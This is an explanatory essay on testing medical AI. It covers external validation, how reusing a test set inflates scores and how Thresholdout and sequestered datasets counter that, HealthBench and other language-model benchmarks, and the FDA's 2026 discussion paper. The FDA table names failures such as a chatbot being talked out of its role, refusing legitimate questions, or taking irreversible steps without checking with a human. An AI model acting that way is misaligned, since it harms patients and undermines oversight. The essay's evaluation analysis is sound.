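Some algorithms work almost as well in a new place. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an AUC of 0.995 for a pneumonia model and 0.984 in a second group of patients. However, the model only had to separate pneumonia from normal X-rays, and hospitals also see patients with other lung diseases that can look like pneumonia. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of eye disease in which AUCs at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. Their own network also kept its accuracy in Indiana when they trained it on data with equal pneumonia rates.

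Rikhye, Loh and colleagues provide the most useful positive evidence in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), where they explain a drop in accuracy and reverse it. They tested a Google model on 2,500 cases that doctors had sent to Stanford's dermatologists for advice. The model's three suggested diagnoses included the right one in 83% of cases from familiar sources, but in 74% of Stanford cases with photos taken in a clinic and 71% of those with photos taken by patients.

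Stanford's cases included more skin infections and fewer cases of acne and eczema than the training data. When the team selected Stanford cases to match the original mix of diseases, accuracy rose to 84% for clinic photos and 79% for patients' photos. The different mix of diseases therefore accounted for most of the gap, and the quality of patients' photos mattered little. The team found no link between errors and skin tone, but only 63 cases were from patients known to have one of the two darkest skin types, too few to rule out a link.

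The researchers then tried several repairs. They used a fifth of the Stanford cases to adjust the model and tested it on the rest:

| Repair | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate the model's scores to fit Stanford's mix of diseases | 4 points for clinic photos, 8 for patients' photos |
| Also retrain on the original cases, resampled to match that mix | A little more |
| Retrain with Stanford cases added, mainly of the less familiar diseases | About 13 points |
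| Adjust only the model's last layer | About 13 points |

The last repair is the most practical because it needs far less computing than retraining the whole model. It still needs several hundred cases with reliable diagnoses, and in this study three dermatologists reviewed each one. Most of the authors worked for Google, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Kunwor and colleagues found that with only about ten labeled images per category, one of the skin foundation models scored 0.41, slightly better than with the full training set. The cancer model stayed at 0.19, so a few local examples help only if the model has already learned useful features.

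Fine-tuning, or adjusting a model on new cases, also closed the skin-tone gap on the Diverse Dermatology Images. Training methods designed to treat groups more equally had not closed the gap without diverse data. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) repeated the fine-tuning result and found a similar, reducible gap between lesions that stand out against the skin and lesions that don't. But the fine-tuning and test images came from the same collection, so these results don't show that the fine-tuned models would work at a third hospital.

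Fine-tuning an algorithm at each hospital also creates a regulatory problem for the device maker. A product fine-tuned at 50 hospitals is effectively 50 slightly different products, and the company's original test doesn't exactly cover any of them. The company could ask the FDA to approve the fine-tuning procedure in advance through a change control plan. Each hospital would then need two separate sets of labeled cases, one to adjust the program and another to check that the adjustment worked.

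## Repeated use of one test set, and test data held back from developers

A test on another hospital's patients is most informative the first time a developer runs it. If the developer uses the score to choose between two programs, or to decide what to fix, the next score on the same patients tends to be a little too high. This happens even if every label is correct and nobody cheats.

### Picking the best of many scores

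Suppose 100 teams each build a program that gives the right answer for 80% of all patients, and each team tests its program on 400 cases. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true 80%, or about 85%. On new patients, the winning program will most likely score about 80%.

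The table shows the average winning score when every program's true accuracy is 80%:

| Programs tested | 400 cases | 1,600 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 86.2% | 83.2% | 81.3% |

For *k* programs, the excess is at most about √(2 ln *k*) standard errors. This bound grows very slowly with *k*, so testing ten times as many programs adds little. Using four times as many cases halves the excess.

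Real programs don't make independent errors. Most of them get the same clear X-rays right and the same blurry ones wrong. If a test set happens to contain few blurry X-rays, all 100 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one program win. When the scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the winner scores about 82.5% instead of 85%. But all 100 scores could still be two points too high because the cases were easy, and comparing the programs with each other wouldn't reveal it.

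### A developer who revises after each test

A single company can get the same inflated score by testing 100 versions of its program and reporting the best. It can inflate the score much further if it uses each result to decide what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive reuse.

Suppose a developer with no useful program submits 101 sets of random guesses on a test set of 400 cases, half of them diseased, and sees only the overall score for each set. The best set will score about 56%. If the developer reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer across the 101 sets for each case, the combined answers will score about 65%. With 401 sets they would score about 79%, but on new patients this method would still be right only half the time.

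Each score revealed a little about the hidden answers, and the vote combined that information. An engineer who keeps only the changes that raise the test score does something similar, usually without realizing it.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed the same effect with a more ordinary workflow. The researchers simulated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set (another name for test data). The simulated analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50% on random labels. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the holdout set to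 choose the measurements, and even 10,000 holdout cases didn't prevent this. Cross-validation, which rotates the cases used for training and testing, wouldn't have prevented it either.

### A test set that gives away less

The simplest remedy is to collect new test cases for every test, but medical cases are expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed a method called Thresholdout that makes reuse safer. The developer has the training data, while a separate program holds the test cases. Whoever runs the test sets a tolerance, such as four percentage points, and a budget, such as ten corrections. It then works like this:

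1. The developer submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on the training data and on the test cases.
2. The program adds some random noise to the tolerance and checks whether the gap between the two accuracies exceeds it.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the test accuracy with random noise added. It also reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the tolerance.
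5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If a model had 86% accuracy on the training data and 84% on the test cases, the reported accuracy would usually be 86%. If its training accuracy were 95% instead, the reported accuracy would be something like 84.5%, and that answer would use up one correction.

The noise keeps any single test case from having much influence on the answers. This idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without revealing whether a particular person is in the data. A developer who can't learn much about individual cases can't fit a model to them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set, and the accuracy it reported was off by no more than the tolerance of about four points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements weakly informative,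 the analyst still found a good classifier.

They also proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of test cases, as long as few of the questions involve overfitting. The theorem is of limited use in medicine because it can require very large test sets. Suppose a company wants to ask about 100 models, with a budget of ten corrections, and wants 95% confidence that every answer is within five points of the truth. The theorem then requires about 55 million test cases. If the company had fixed all 100 models in advance, a standard bound would require about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones. A hospital or company could also use looser settings, but it would be relying on simulations rather than on the proof.

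Neural networks often score close to 100% on their training images, so the gap between training and test accuracy would exceed the tolerance nearly every time, and ten submissions would exhaust the budget. The theorem also holds if the first estimate doesn't come from the training data, so a company could use the accuracy on its tuning data instead.

FDA scientists adapted Thresholdout to AUC, a performance measure reported for many medical programs. In *Test data reuse for the evaluation of continuously evolving classification algorithms*, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) simulated developers repeatedly modifying an algorithm and testing it on the same cases. Without Thresholdout, this led to overfitting even though the developers saw only an overall score. Thresholdout substantially reduced the overfitting but made each reported result somewhat more uncertain.

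AUC is harder to protect than accuracy because one patient can affect it more. In a test set of 1,000 people, 50 of them diseased, replacing one patient changes accuracy by at most 0.001. But AUC compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, so replacing one diseased patient can change it by up to 0.02. Hiding that patient's influence takes about 20 times as much noise, which makes the method least practical for rare diseases, where developers would most like to reuse cases.

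A tester can also reveal less by answering only "pass" or "fail". Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so a developer with a fixed strategy can end up with at most 1,024 different models. If each of those models has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading result, the chance for the developer's final model is at most about one in a thousand. Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this bound.

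*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), which the FDA funded, applies the idea to a company that keeps updating its product. The usual correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of updates, which is too strict when the updates resemble each other. The paper's procedures account for this, and when an update passes, they transfer its share of the permitted error rate to later updates. A company can therefore get more good updates approved on the same test data. The procedures would suit a change control plan, although the FDA's guidance on reuse relies on simpler controls, such as limiting how often a company may use each case.

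### What competitions showed

The experiments with random labels show that overfitting to a test set is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Kaggle competitions provide a direct check because they use two hidden test sets. Teams see their scores on one throughout the contest, and the organizers use the other only for the final ranking. If teams overfit to the first set, their scores should drop on the second.

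*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared teams' scores during 120 Kaggle competitions with their final scores on separate test cases, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It probably helped that the teams' models tend to make similar errors, that Kaggle limits daily submissions, and that many of the test sets were large. The teams also knew that the final ranking would use other cases, so they had a good reason not to chase small gains on the first set. A company that will report its score on the same cases it has been using has a reason to chase those gains.

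Most of those contests were not medical. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) covers eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle. In most of them, the winner's lead over the other leading teams was smaller than the typical difference between one team's scores on the two test sets. The clearest case of overfitting was a contest to outline pneumothoraces on chest X-rays, where scores fell on the final test set by more than the winner's lead. The winning program may still be good, but ranking first is not enough reason for the pneumothorax company to license it.

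These results fit the theory reasonably well. With thousands of cases and similar models, reuse does little harm. Medical contests are often much smaller. The review by Reinke and colleagues found a median of 102 test cases and 12 teams. If all 12 programs are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the winner's score will be four to five percentage points too high on average. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, it will still be more than two points too high, which is larger than many published improvements.

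### Whether a lead is more than luck

Some of the same researchers checked how many published improvements could be due to chance. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The main task in 126 papers was classification, such as deciding whether a disease is present, and in the other 221 it was segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumor.

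| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that tested for statistical significance | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead of the best method | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance that the lead is false | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% chance | 58% | 25% |

More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods. The lead is measured in accuracy for classification and in the Dice score for segmentation. The Dice score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two outlines overlap.

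Whether a lead is convincing depends on how often the two programs disagree. Suppose program A is right on 405 of 500 X-rays and program B on 400. On 45 of the X-rays, only one of them is right: A on 25 and B on 20. On the other 455, both are right or both are wrong, so those X-rays don't help show which is better. A split of 25 to 20 is weak evidence, leaving a chance of roughly 23% that A isn't better. With eight times as many X-rays and the same proportions, the split would be 200 to 160, and the chance would fall to about 2%. Christodoulou and colleagues likewise found that confirming a lead of 0.01 in classification takes a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images. In segmentation, it takes about ten times the median, or roughly 620 images. Segmentation needs fewer images because each outline contains much more information than a single yes or no.

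The 86% figure is the share of classification papers for which the chance of a false claim was above 5%, not the share of claims that are false. The researchers didn't have each program's answers, so they used other datasets to estimate how often programs agree. Their conclusion held when they varied that estimate. But the calculation assumes that each lead came from a single comparison. If a team tried 20 versions and published the best, the real chance of a false claim is higher.

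Most companies seeking FDA clearance only have to match a predicate device, so a doubtful one-point lead over a rival matters less to the FDA than to a hospital choosing between products. Such a lead also matters early in development, when a company may pick a published method because of a lead that was due to chance.

### The sequestered images at MIDRC

A company can't easily prove that it used a public test set only once, but an independent organization that holds the cases and runs the tests can record each use. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is the most developed US attempt at this for medical images. It started in August 2020 to support COVID-19 research. The American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine jointly lead it, and the University of Chicago hosts it, according to UChicago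 Medicine's *MIDRC lends medical imaging expertise to new biomedical data program*.

MIDRC releases about 80% of its images to the public and sequesters about 20% for testing. The two parts should contain similar patients, or a program could do badly on the sequestered part just because the patients there are older. MIDRC (2023) described a method for this by Baughan and colleagues, two of whom work at the FDA. The method uses stratified sampling, which sorts patients into groups with the same combination of characteristics, such as age, sex, race, ethnicity, COVID-19 status and type of scan, and then divides each group between the open and sequestered parts.

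Suppose 500 of 5,000 patients belong to one ethnic group. A random 20% sample would contain 100 of them on average, but anywhere from about 82 to 118 would not be unusual. Stratified sampling keeps the number much closer to 100. It helps less with very small groups. If only ten patients belong to an ethnic group, the method will divide them among many combinations of age, sex and scan type, often with one patient in each. It can't put 20% of each combination in the test set, because each patient must be either entirely in the test set or entirely outside it.

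Matching MIDRC's open and sequestered parts to each other doesn't make either one representative of the United States, or make the sequestered part an external test for every company. Both parts come from the same hospitals, so if a company trains its program on the open images, a shortcut that works on those will probably also work on the sequestered ones. The test would be much stricter for a company that trained on other hospitals' images.

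Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* outlines how a test would work. The developer finishes the program, defines its task and intended patients, and sends MIDRC a request. MIDRC advises on the test and draws a suitable sample from the sequestered images. It runs the program in an isolated computing environment and measures the performance itself. The results go into separate reports for the developer and the FDA. MIDRC can draw a different sample for each request, so a revised program need not be tested on the same cases.

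MIDRC has received imaging studies much faster than it has released them. In the spring of 2024, it had received 309,270 studies and released 172,889. By February 11, 2025, it had received 567,397 and released 189,997, according to Kinahan. The number received had risen by 83% and the number released by 10%, with the other 377,400 studies still pending. US centers perform more than 607 million imaging procedures a year. If MIDRC sequesters a fifth of the 567,397 studies, it will have about 113,000 for testing.

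That is a large pool for common conditions, but the images also need labels that fit the task. Most of MIDRC's early images came from patients tested for COVID-19. The pneumothorax company would need radiologists to find the pneumothoraces in the sequestered X-rays without revealing their answers to its engineers.

It is unclear how many developers use MIDRC. Its 2024 update counts 31 algorithms, and more than 220 people attended its workshop that April, mostly online, but neither figure is a count of users. It is also unknown whether any FDA authorization has relied on a MIDRC test. Kinahan describes the route to the FDA but doesn't name a device that has taken it. A device could have taken it without the public knowing, since FDA summaries often omit the source of the test data.

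MIDRC depends on government money. The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, part of NIH, has funded it from the start. Later support came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious health technology, and from a national program that gives researchers access to AI resources. In April 2024, MIDRC's leaders began planning how to sustain it for the next three to five years. Kinahan presents the testing service as one way to do that.

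### A marketplace for scans

ARPA-H and the FDA have also planned a marketplace where developers could get images for training and testing. ARPA-H announced the partnership in early 2024 and asked companies, hospitals and researchers for advice. Ileana Hancu, who managed the project, said that companies had gone "back to the drawing board" after the FDA asked for more diverse training or test data. The FDA's science laboratories were to write the marketplace's operating procedures and decide how to govern it.

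ARPA-H (2024) invited proposals that December for INDEX (Imaging Data Exchange). The platform was to connect hospitals that have images with developers who need them, and to include tools for assessing algorithms. It would begin with pathology slides, one area of radiology and one kind of surgical video. Applicants had to submit a business plan as well as a technical design. In ARPA-H's *Imaging Data Exchange*, the FDA's role is to develop tools for evaluating the quality and use of the data, which is narrower than its role in the first announcement. Better documentation would help reviewers, but ARPA-H's plan does not commit the FDA to accept test results from the platform.

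On November 16, 2026, ARPA-H announced an award for Harbor Health Cloud, a project with much the same purpose. Bruce (2026), in *Boston Children’s, U of Utah land up to $42M for medical AI*, reported that Boston Children's Hospital and the University of Utah will receive up to $42 million to build it, and that the images will stay in the hospitals. Deans (2026), who attended the announcement, reported in *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides* that ARPA-H's chief medical officer, Rafid Fadul, gave the example of acoustic neuromas, tumors on the nerve that runs from the inner ear to the brain. One hospital may see only a few of them, but many hospitals together could have enough to train or test a program.

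Fadul didn't explain what access would cost, who could request it or how hospitals would take part. Deans says these details will affect whether small hospitals contribute, and so whether the images represent more than large research centers. He also says developers need to know whether an image came from a routine exam or a referral, and which scanner was used.

Making data easier to get through a marketplace doesn't by itself make a test independent. If one company can train on images that another can test on, the operator has to record who used which images or set some aside that nobody can train on. Harbor's design would make either measure easier to enforce, because developers wouldn't have their own copies of the images. ARPA-H has not announced that any images will be reserved for testing.

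### Sending the algorithm to the hospitals

If images can't leave a hospital, the program has to be sent there and tested on site, which researchers call federated testing. In MedPerf, a committee first defines the task, how cases are prepared and how results are scored. Each hospital registers its dataset without uploading any images, and the developer packages the program so that it runs the same way everywhere. After the run, each hospital checks the results and decides whether to send them to a central server. The organizers of a 2022 contest on brain tumor scans used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites around the world.

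Sensitivity results from different hospitals are easy to combine, but the separate figures are more useful. If a program detects 90 of 100 cases at one hospital and 30 of 50 at another, its overall sensitivity is 120 of 150, or 80%. The separate figures, 90% and 60%, show that it missed a much larger share of cases at the second hospital.

Calculating AUC for all the patients together, by contrast, requires the program's score for every patient, because it also compares diseased patients at one hospital with healthy ones at another. Hospitals that share only summaries can calculate their own AUCs and average them. The average is often the better measure, because ranking X-rays only by hospital, as Zech and colleagues did, can give a high AUC for the pooled patients, while the average of the hospitals' separate AUCs would be 0.5.

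Federated testing makes it harder to find out why a program failed. If sensitivity is 60% at one hospital, the cause could be the patients, the scanner or careless labeling, and the developer can't look at the images. Someone at the hospital has to investigate, which takes time that a small hospital may not have. A developer can also still overfit to the test data by repeatedly sending revised programs and getting scores back, so the organizers need to limit the scores they return or add noise to them, as Thresholdout does.

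### What secrecy costs

Outsiders found many of the errors in public chest X-ray labels by looking at the images, which they can't do with sequestered data. A company whose program scores worse than expected may suspect the labels are wrong, but it can't ask to see the cases its program supposedly missed, because that would reveal some of the answers.

The organization that holds the data can check the labels without releasing them. It could have several experts label each case independently, and it could publish how often they disagreed. It could also send a case to a new panel whenever several good programs contradict the label. The programs might rely on the same shortcut, so the panel should look at the image without knowing the programs' answers.

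Publishing cases after a few years of use would also help, because outsiders could then check the labels and judge how careful the organization had been. The organization would replace the published cases with new ones, which it needs to add anyway as scanners and treatments change. Scores from different years would no longer be directly comparable, but the organization could run a few older programs on both the old and new cases to see how much harder the new ones are.

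A testing service that holds back its data needs staff and money every year, whereas a public dataset can stay online for decades with little maintenance. Public funding lets small companies use the service, but a grant can end before the data are due for replacement. Fees from developers are steadier if enough of them want tests, though an organization that depends on fees may not want a reputation for strict testing. Charging for each test would discourage developers from submitting 20 slightly different versions, but it would be hardest on start-ups, which have the most to gain from a test set they don't have to build themselves.

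## Benchmarks for language models and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper

Every test described so far compares a program's output with a reference answer, such as the position of a heartbeat, a disease label or the outline of a tumor. A language model answers in sentences, which are harder to score. Suppose a patient types "my chest feels tight and I've run out of my blood pressure pills" into a health chatbot. Hundreds of differently worded replies would be acceptable, and the chatbot may answer the same message well once and badly the next time. A fixed set of test cases also can't cover everything patients might type.

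Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA considers these devices different because they accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs and perform several subtasks. They can also change whenever someone updates the model, its instructions or the software around it.

Even a simple accuracy figure is ambiguous when a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. Suppose two chatbots each give safe advice 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of the questions while the other fails at random. A test that asks each question once wouldn't distinguish them. If a tester asks the second chatbot the same question five times, the chance of five safe answers is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

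### Scoring an answer written in sentences

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model being tested has to answer. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads each reply and decides which criteria it meets. A reply's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned.

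Take an invented conversation in which a woman writes that her father's face has suddenly started drooping on one side, a common sign of a stroke:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Asks when the drooping began | 7 | No | Yes |
| Explains the possible causes | 6 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 5 | Yes | Yes |
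| Advises waiting until morning | −8 | No | No |
| Score | | 15 of 28, or 54% | 18 of 28, or 64% |

Reply B scores higher although it leaves out the advice that could save the man's life. The doctors could give the ambulance criterion more points, but whenever points are added into a total, a model can make up for a dangerous omission by doing well on other criteria. HealthBench also reports scores by theme, including emergency referrals, and these are more useful for judging safety than the overall score.

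When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. On a subset of 1,000 harder conversations, o3 scored 32%, and OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores don't show how current products perform.

MedHELM, from Stanford, covers more kinds of medical work. It matches 35 benchmarks to a list of 121 tasks in five categories, which 29 clinicians reviewed. Software can check answers to questions with one correct answer, and a jury of several language models scores open-ended answers. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43. The jury was therefore about as good as another clinician, but this is a weak standard because the clinicians agreed so little with each other.

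DeepSeek R1 ranked first of nine models in MedHELM's 2025 results, winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons. A win rate depends on the other models tested, so adding three weak models would raise DeepSeek R1's rate even if the model itself hadn't changed. The scores by category are easier to interpret. Models scored 0.73 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes but 0.56 to 0.72 on supporting clinical decisions, which is closer to the work that makes software a medical device.

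### Tests that models have seen or outgrown

A company that trains its own X-ray program knows which images it used, but one that builds a product on another firm's language model usually doesn't know what the model was trained on. The training data may include public benchmarks or web pages that discuss their answers, which is called contamination. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that many leading models have no publicly documented analysis of contamination.

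Researchers can look for signs of memorization by changing a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped the brand and generic names of drugs in medical exam questions, and accuracy fell by 1% to 10%. They also found test questions in widely used training data. The drop could come from memorization or from a model handling one name for a drug better than the other.

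Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a larger change to 68 exam questions, replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for the least affected of six models and by 38 points for the most affected. Some of this drop is unrelated to contamination, because rejecting every specific answer is harder than recognizing a familiar one. A hospital would still want to know that a model with a high exam score can lose a third of it this way.

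Even an uncontaminated benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found saturation in nearly half of the benchmarks it examined, and more often in older ones. Benchmarks curated by experts were less likely to be saturated than crowdsourced ones, while hiding the test data made no difference. The paper examined general benchmarks, not medical ones. Its finding about hidden test data doesn't weaken the case for sequestering, which can prevent contamination even though scores will still rise as models improve.

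When models score near the maximum, errors in the answer key can affect scores more than differences between the models do. As with mislabeled X-rays, a model that reproduces the errors can outscore one that answers every question correctly, and a language model may reproduce them because the key was in its training data.

Public benchmarks may also be unrepresentative of real use. An exam question sets out the relevant facts clearly, whereas patients leave facts out, misspell drug names and change the subject. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA lists contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with public benchmarks.

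### What the FDA put up for discussion

The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The agency says it is not proposing to change how it regulates these devices or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

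Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. It accepted the first change control plans in 2020, long before it had guidance on them. Companies may therefore learn what the FDA expects of language models by watching which products it authorizes.

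The FDA starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples:

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs someone to act | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
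| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A company can't lower the risk of an output by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA is considering whether the same function is riskier when patients use it, since they may be less able to notice a mistake. Sending too many people to the emergency department also counts as an error. A chatbot can start with general information and become more directive during a conversation, so a test of single replies could put it in the wrong part of the grid.

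Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. A company can use the grid to think about risk, but can't yet use it to budget for testing.

### Ten things to test

The FDA's main idea is to assess these devices somewhat as licensing bodies assess doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency describing the approach as "inspired, at a high level," by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. A test can't cover every message a chatbot will receive, just as an exam can't cover every patient a doctor will meet. But the comparison is limited because an examiner can usually assume that a doctor who handles a difficult case will also handle an easy one, while a language model may fail on an easy question because of its wording.

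The first part of the assessment would be benchmarking, which means testing the device without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a company would choose according to the device's use and risk. The failures in the table are examples of what each element is meant to catch:

| Group | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Reassures a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
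| Safety | Staying within its role | Lets a user talk it into advice it isn't meant to give, or refuses a legitimate question |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Sounds certain about outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Overlooks a drug interaction |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Settles on a diagnosis without asking follow-up questions |
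| Clinical proficiency | Calculations and measurements | Ignores kidney function when working out a dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Uses terms the patient doesn't understand |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Changes its advice when the user rewords the question |
| Generalizability | Results for different groups | Does worse with some accents or dialects |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Takes an irreversible step without checking with a human |

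The last element applies only to agentic devices, which carry out tasks in several steps. HealthBench overlaps with much of the safety and communication material. But an average score over 5,000 different conversations doesn't show whether a model gives consistent answers to one question asked in five ways, so a company would need to test that separately.

Under the FDA's approach, a company would test the finished device rather than the underlying model alone. The law firm WSGR explains that instructions, retrieval (looking up documents before answering), guardrails and the user interface can change how a device performs. A company therefore couldn't rely on the score that OpenAI or Google published for the model. For example, good retrieval may correct an outdated fact, while a strict guardrail may block a reply that a patient urgently needs.

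The FDA mostly uses "benchmarks" to mean published, reusable tests and datasets, but it would also consider tests that a company builds for its own device, according to WSGR. Published tests make products easier to compare. A company's own test can fit the product more closely and is less likely to be in the model's training data, but outsiders can't check whether it was too easy.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA did not first address how a company should decide what counts as good enough when a device's outputs vary. She also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. The ECG standard EC57 has no pass mark either, but the maker of an arrhythmia detector can compare its scores with those of a similar device, known as a predicate. Few if any language model devices have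 a predicate.

The FDA suggests several comparators, including a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. According to WSGR, the agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with what patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist. The choice of comparator could decide whether a device passes. A chatbot that missed 8% of emergencies would do worse than a panel that missed 2%, but better than patients on their own if they failed to recognize 20%.

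### Who marks the exam

Someone has to judge the answers in a free-text test, and the FDA wants that person to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. The same expectation would apply to a language model used as the judge. HealthBench's standard setup wouldn't meet it for a product built on an OpenAI model, because the grader is also an OpenAI model. The device company could use a different grader, but its scores might then not be comparable with published ones.

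The consultancy Innolitics reads the FDA's wording as accepting language models as judges under certain conditions. This reading is plausible, but a discussion paper can't commit the agency to it. Innolitics has advocated this method since 2024 and sells related services. It argues that the method would cut costs because a company could have experts judge 1,000 answers instead of 10,000, then use their judgments to prepare a language model that judges the rest.

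The human sample matters because the judge's mistakes can distort the apparent error rate. Suppose 2% of a device's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers. On 10,000 answers, it flags 160 of the 200 unsafe ones and 196 of the 9,800 safe ones. The apparent error rate is 3.6%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

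The company can correct for this if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. But 1,000 human-checked answers would contain only about 20 unsafe ones. If the judge catches 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 58% to 92%. The company would do better to have experts check extra answers from conversations where unsafe advice is likely.

The FDA also asks whether qualified third parties could hold sequestered datasets, run parts of the assessment or provide expert judges. They might also develop standards that the agency could recognize, or tools that it could qualify. WSGR reports that the FDA cites two possible models: its Medical Device Development Tools program and a scheme for accrediting laboratories that test devices against standards. If a third party developed a recognized test for emergency advice, for example, language models would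 have something like the ECG standard. Unlike the ECG recordings, the test's questions would need to stay secret and change regularly.

Another proposal could help with contamination. The developer of a foundation model could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could cite in their submissions with the developer's permission. Innolitics says the FDA would like the file to cover the origin of the training data and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Reviewers might then be able to check whether the training data had included a public benchmark. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

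### From benchmark to clinic

High benchmark scores don't show what happens when people use a device. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. The models tested are now old, but newer ones would also have to get the relevant facts from users and give advice that users follow.

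The FDA therefore describes a second part of the assessment, clinical confirmation. It lists five approaches, roughly in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

- Run the device on stored messages or records from real patients.
- Run it in a working clinic but hide its outputs from everyone involved in care ("shadow deployment").
- Have trained actors play patients and talk to it.
- Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
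- Conduct a prospective study, in some cases a randomized trial.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. The first two approaches avoid risk to patients, but they can't detect the problem that Bean and colleagues found, because nobody acts on the device's answers. Actors can reveal some of it, though they know their symptoms from a script. For a chatbot meant for patients, only a study with real users can measure whether they understand and follow the advice.

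A test needs many emergencies, but they are rare in ordinary conversations. A device that recognizes 100 out of 100 could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes, and one obvious answer is to enrich the test with emergencies, as developers of X-ray programs do with diseased cases.

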